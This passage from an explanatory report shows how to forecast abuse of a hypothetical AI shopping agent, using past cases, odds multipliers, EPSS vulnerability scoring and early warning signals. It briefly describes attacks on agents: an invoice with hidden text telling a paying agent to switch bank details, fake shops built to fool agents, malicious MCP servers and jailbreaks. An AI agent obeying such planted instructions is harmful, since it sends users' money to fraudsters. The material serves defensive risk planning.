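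A risk estimate can be useful without a date, though. The biosecurity experts estimated that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That helps a government whether the danger comes next year or in five years, as long as the safeguards can be in place first. It is less useful to a manager who has to decide which month to staff a fraud team.

Cyber models can be tested against events within a few years. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock files and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect security companies to be able to detect an increase that large. They also want to publish predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI. Such trials would be a clearer test than crime figures, because a rise in attacks is hard to trace to any one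 level of AI ability while AI keeps improving and criminals change their methods.

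## What would a forecast for a new agentic feature look like?

Suppose a company lets its AI assistant open accounts and spend users' money. Starting from the past cases, a forecaster might put the chance of large-scale theft from users at about 1% in the first week, 15% within three months and 40% within a year. The one-year chances of fraud by users and of harassment are both lower. These numbers depend heavily on judgement, but writing them down shows which judgements matter and lets people check the forecast later.

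The company is invented, but parts of the feature exist. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, began letting AI agents open accounts, start paid subscriptions and buy web addresses for their users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service, launched on 13 November, that lets agents pay for things without access to the user's card details. The user must pass a security check for every purchase, and the service is at first open only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

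The hypothetical feature launches on 1 March 2027 to all 100 million users of the assistant. It lets the assistant open accounts at shops and online services and spend up to $200 a week without the user approving each purchase. To use it, people need a verified phone number and a payment card in their own name.

### Writing the questions

| Type of abuse | Question | Sources that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
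| Fraud by users | Have people used the agent to open 1,000 accounts under false identities, or to make 1,000 purchases with stolen cards? | Company reports, court documents, police |
| Theft from users | Have 1,000 users lost money because somebody deceived or hijacked their agent? | Company reports, regulators, banks |
| Harassment | Have people used the agent to send 1,000 unwanted orders or sign-ups to others? | Company reports, police, news investigations with a count |

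The answer is also yes if the company withdraws the feature, or takes it away from a whole group of users, because of that type of abuse. Banning individual accounts or blocking particular shops doesn't count. Abuse has to reach the threshold by 8 March 2027, 1 June 2027 or 1 March 2028, but the evidence can come up to six months later, because AI incidents often take months to be recorded. If the evidence doesn't show when the total reached 1,000, an outside judge uses the latest possible date.

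"Lost money" also needs a definition. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an agent pay its routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use different bank details. The owner gave the agent permission to pay but never approved that payment, and it is unclear under British rules who should bear the loss. The question therefore counts the loss even if somebody later refunds it.

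National fraud totals can't settle these questions. Britain's fraud reporting service recorded a 370% increase in reports that named AI as an enabler in 2025–26, as RUSI notes, but that figure doesn't show which product the criminals used.

For a product this large, 1,000 is a low threshold. If 2 million people each made one purchase through the agent in the first month and one purchase in a thousand was fraudulent, there would be 2,000 fraudulent purchases. The company would probably see many of them in its records, but the public might never learn the number. The probabilities below are for publicly documented abuse. For its own planning, the company should estimate the same probabilities for abuse found in its internal records, which would be much higher. It should also choose a threshold that would change a decision, such as losses above 0.1% of spending.

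### From past cases to a probability

Based on survival estimates from past cases, the estimated chance of large-scale abuse within a year is 20% for profit-seeking abuse, 20% for marketplace attacks and 50% for harassment. Fraud by users belongs in the profit-seeking class. Theft from users is most like marketplace attacks, which also target a product's own users. The 12-month estimates are a better starting point than the three-month ones because the three-month estimate for profit-seeking abuse is 0%, which would stay at 0% whatever it was multiplied by.

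The calculation halves all three percentages, on the assumption that for every recorded case, another feature caused no trouble and went unrecorded. OpenAI's Instant Checkout may be one of these missing features. OpenAI launched it in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). It would count as a censored case unless OpenAI dropped it because of abuse.

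The forecaster next converts each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The forecaster can multiply odds by any positive number, and the matching probability will stay below 100%.

| Step | Fraud by users | Theft from users | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past cases within a year | 20% | 20% | 50% |
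| Halved for missing quiet features | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Converted to odds | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Access | × 2 = 0.22 | × 4 = 0.44 | × 1 = 0.33 |
| Payoff | × 4 = 0.89 | × 2 = 0.89 | × ½ = 0.17 |
| Friction | × ½ = 0.44 | × ½ = 0.44 | × ½ = 0.08 |
| Existing alternatives | × ½ = 0.22 | × 1½ = 0.67 | × 1 = 0.08 |
| Chance within a year | 18% | 40% | 8% |

Each multiplier compares the new feature with the past cases in its class. Thieves had to wait for Android Market and ClawHub to gain users, but this feature has 100 million potential victims on its first day, so access quadruples the odds of theft. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers ban AI agents, but these bans offer little protection because a thief's fake shop would accept them. Access only doubles the odds of fraud by users, because a fraudster needs the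 tool rather than many victims. It doesn't change the odds of harassment, since Twitter and Grok also had large audiences.

The payoff multiplier is highest for fraud by users because this feature lets them spend money directly, which abusers could not do in any of the profit-seeking cases. Direct access to money also doubles the odds of theft, because attackers on marketplaces often stole passwords that they still had to turn into cash. Harassers gain less from this feature than from Grok because few people other than the recipient see an unwanted parcel.

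Friction halves all three odds because phone and card checks make bulk fraud more expensive, the spending limit caps what a thief can take from each user, and a harasser's own name is on the card. In September 2026, a coalition of banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Hiding card details, as ChatGPT Wallet does, helps prevent that exposure but doesn't stop an agent from paying a fraudster.

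Existing alternatives can make abuse less or more likely. Fraudsters can already buy accounts in bulk, so they have less need for the agent. Thieves, however, could use the same fake shops to deceive both people and agents. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley collapsed in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies of the site. According to RUSI, a scam-checking service reported in June that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its shopping answers. Harassers can already place unwanted orders by hand, which reduces their need for an agent, but an agent could place hundreds after a single request, so the two effects roughly cancel.

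These multipliers are all guesses, and multiplying them may count the same advantage twice, because a large audience is part of what makes the payoff attractive. The assumption about quiet features matters even more. The chance of theft within a year would be 60% if no features were missing, and 11% if nine were missing for every recorded case. The original 20% also had an interval from 0 to 88%.

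The same method can show the effect of a design choice. If the company limited the feature to a small group of paying users and required their approval for every purchase, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Wallet, the access multiplier for theft might fall from 4 to 1 and the friction multiplier from ½ to ¼. The chance of large-scale theft within a year would then fall from 40% to 8%. Some risk would remain because people can approve a purchase from a convincing fake shop.

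### One week, three months, one year

If the hazard of theft stayed constant, a 40% chance within a year would mean 12% within three months and 1% within a week. The three-month forecast is higher, at 15%, because the launch will attract attention and fake shops already exist. For fraud by users, the forecast puts slightly less of the risk early, because fraudsters need time to find out which schemes pay. It puts much of the harassment risk early, because two of the three harassment cases that became large-scale within a year did so within nine days.

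| | One week | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by users | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |
| Theft from users | 1% | 15% | 40% |
| Harassment | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| At least one of them, if independent | 3% | 22% | 55% |

A few checks can reveal inconsistent numbers. Each probability must stay the same or rise as the period gets longer. The chance of at least one type of abuse can't be lower than the largest of the three individual probabilities or higher than their sum, so the one-year figure must be between 40% and 66%. It would be about 55% if the three types were independent, but it is probably a little lower because a weakness that attracts one type of abuser may attract another.

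The forecast also implies that if three months pass without large-scale theft, the chance for the rest of the year should be (40 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 29%. A forecaster who would still say 40% at that point, or would drop to 5%, should revise the original numbers.

### A forecast that changes every day

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) has published forecasts of this kind for software flaws since 2021. Every day, for each published flaw, it estimates the probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit it in the next 30 days. Its first version used 16 inputs to forecast the first year after a flaw's publication. Users found a year impractical for deciding what to patch next, so the second version switched to 30 days.

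*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which had 1,477 inputs, including published attack code, mentions on Twitter, the software's maker and the age of the flaw. The developers tested it on attacks in December 2022. Flaws with a score of at least 36% made up 3.5% of all flaws. Attackers targeted 78.5% of those within 30 days, and the targeted ones made up 67.8% of all the flaws attacked.

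The third version of EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162. Attackers targeted only about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS did much better than that, but comparing it with the 0.25 for always answering 50% exaggerates how well it did. Forecasts of rare abuse of AI features also need to be compared with the base rate.

The model also needs maintenance. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which now develops the model, reports that the third version slowly lost a little accuracy over two years. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

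Outside tests have been less favorable to EPSS. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) recorded each flaw's score 30 days after publication and checked whether the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to a catalogue of exploited flaws within the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS's top 5% included 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, compared with five for the standard severity score. For early 2026, it included three of 11, compared with four for the severity score. The test left out 92 flaws from 2025 that CISA had already listed by day 30, so it doesn't show how well EPSS predicts the fastest attacks.

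*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked back at all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% in monthly snapshots before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score at all. That is a poor record for a warning system, but it doesn't prove the probabilities wrong. If 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 5%, we would expect about 50 of them to be exploited.

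According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), EPSS also gives too low a score to flaws that attackers have already exploited, because it doesn't use its own records of past attacks as an input. (The third version did take into account whether CISA had listed a flaw.) The paper suggests replacing the score with 100% for any flaw known to have been exploited, if the aim is to fix those flaws as well. Similarly, once someone confirms large-scale theft through the agent, the company should forecast the next wave instead of the first.

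The company could train a model like EPSS to estimate the chance that a particular shop will defraud an agent in the next 30 days, then add up the estimates to update its forecast for the whole feature. It would have data from millions of purchases at many thousands of shops. Nobody could train such a model on launches of AI features, because there are far too few, whereas EPSS uses evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month.

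### What to watch after launch

| Early signal | When it appeared in a past case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forum talk | Three weeks after ChatGPT's release | Many ideas never become attacks |
| Lookalike shops or add-ons | On ClawHub, nine days before the total passed 1,000 | Scanners disagree about what is malicious |
| Banned accounts | About five months after Claude Code's preview | Numbers rise when detection improves |
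| Victim reports | A year before anyone published totals for AirTags | Victims may not know the agent was involved |

No one seems to have measured how often these signals are false alarms for AI agents, but researchers have done so for software flaws. Metasploit is a widely used collection of ready-made attack tools. In the test by Jacobs and colleagues, attackers targeted 60.5% of the flaws in Metasploit within 30 days, so about two in five were false alarms. The attacked flaws in Metasploit made up only 14.9% of all the flaws attacked, so a company that waited for a signal like this would miss most attacks.

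Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if abuse is coming / chance of the signal if it isn't)

Suppose the chance of large-scale theft in the next 30 days is 5%, or odds of 0.053, and the company finds a group of fake shops designed to fool its agents. Suppose also that it would find such a group 60% of the time when large-scale theft is coming and 15% of the time otherwise. The discovery is four times as likely when theft is coming, so the odds quadruple to 0.21 and the chance rises to 17%. Finding criminals discussing the agent on forums would barely change the forecast. If they do this 90% of the time before large-scale theft and 70% of the time otherwise, the chance rises only from 5% to 6%.

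These percentages are invented, and a company would have to replace them with figures from its own records as those accumulate. It should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Forum posts about fake shops the company has just found, for example, add little new evidence.

It helps if the company decides in advance what it will do at each level of risk, because otherwise a manager who dislikes the forecast can always find a reason to wait for more evidence. For example, the company could require approval for purchases from unfamiliar shops whenever the forecast 30-day chance of theft exceeds 10%.

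### What testing before launch can reveal

Testers can find out whether an attack works, but not when somebody will try it. Researchers at Invariant Labs, for example, demonstrated malicious MCP servers about five months before the first known real one. A forecaster with that result should have raised their estimate of the chance of such an attack, but couldn't have used it to predict the date.

A clean test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If testers try 300 attacks on the agent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, 2,000 attempts a month by real attackers would mean 20 thefts a month. This assumes that real attacks resemble the testers', but real attackers will keep changing their methods until something works.

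Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company's own testers missed. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that attackers could have used a phishing link to create malicious agents. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies with rules for AI flaws, most accepted reports of hidden instructions that hijack a system, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

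A staged release shows how real people use a feature, and OpenAI gives learning as one reason for starting with a small group. If the invented company first gives the feature to 10,000 people for a month and records no thefts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 2 million active users would suffer 600 thefts a month, and the total would pass the threshold in the second month.

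Even that calculation is too optimistic, because thieves have little reason to attack a feature with 10,000 users. A staged release can also miss incidents that do happen, such as the student's GPT-2 experiment in Idaho. It more reliably reveals abuse that needs only one person and a target, as ElevenLabs's test version did within days. If the trial reveals no abuse, the invented company should therefore lower its forecast for harassment, provided the trial included people other than loyal customers. It should leave its forecast for theft almost unchanged.

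### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast could give abusers ideas. EPSS scores have carried that risk for years, since attackers can look them up like anyone else. But those scores mostly summarize public information, whereas a company's forecast may draw on private tests that show which attacks work. The danger also depends on what is holding abusers back. Professional thieves already know that an agent with money is worth attacking. A forecast might help harassers more, since users could edit photos with Grok for months before the idea of using it for harassment caught on.

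A reasonable compromise is to publish the questions and probabilities for theft and fraud, and keep the test results private. The company could give the harassment forecast and its full reasoning to an outside auditor before launch, so that someone can score the forecast later. Complete secrecy would make it harder for banks and shops, which also have to prepare for the feature.

The other objection is that a good forecast can lead a company to prevent the predicted abuse, which makes the forecast look wrong. If the company sees the 40% chance of theft, adds approval for every purchase, and has no thefts that year, critics may say the forecast exaggerated the danger. The company can avoid this by writing a separate forecast for each design before launch. If approval alone cuts the friction multiplier from ½ to ¼, the chance of theft falls from 40% to 25%. The judge then scores only the 25%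 forecast, because the company never launched the design without approval.

That is fair to the forecaster, but it leaves the 40% untested. EPSS offers a partial solution because it counts attempts to exploit a flaw even if they fail, so a company that patches its software doesn't erase the evidence of attacks. The agent's makers could likewise forecast attempted thefts, including the ones they block. Blocked attempts show that thieves are interested even when nobody loses money, although strong safeguards may eventually persuade them to stop trying.

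The company could learn more by introducing approval at different times for randomly chosen groups of users and comparing their losses. But that would leave some users less protected for longer, which is hard to justify if the company already has good evidence that approval works. The company could more easily justify comparing two safeguards that seem equally good, such as a lower spending limit and a day's delay before the agent can pay an unfamiliar shop.
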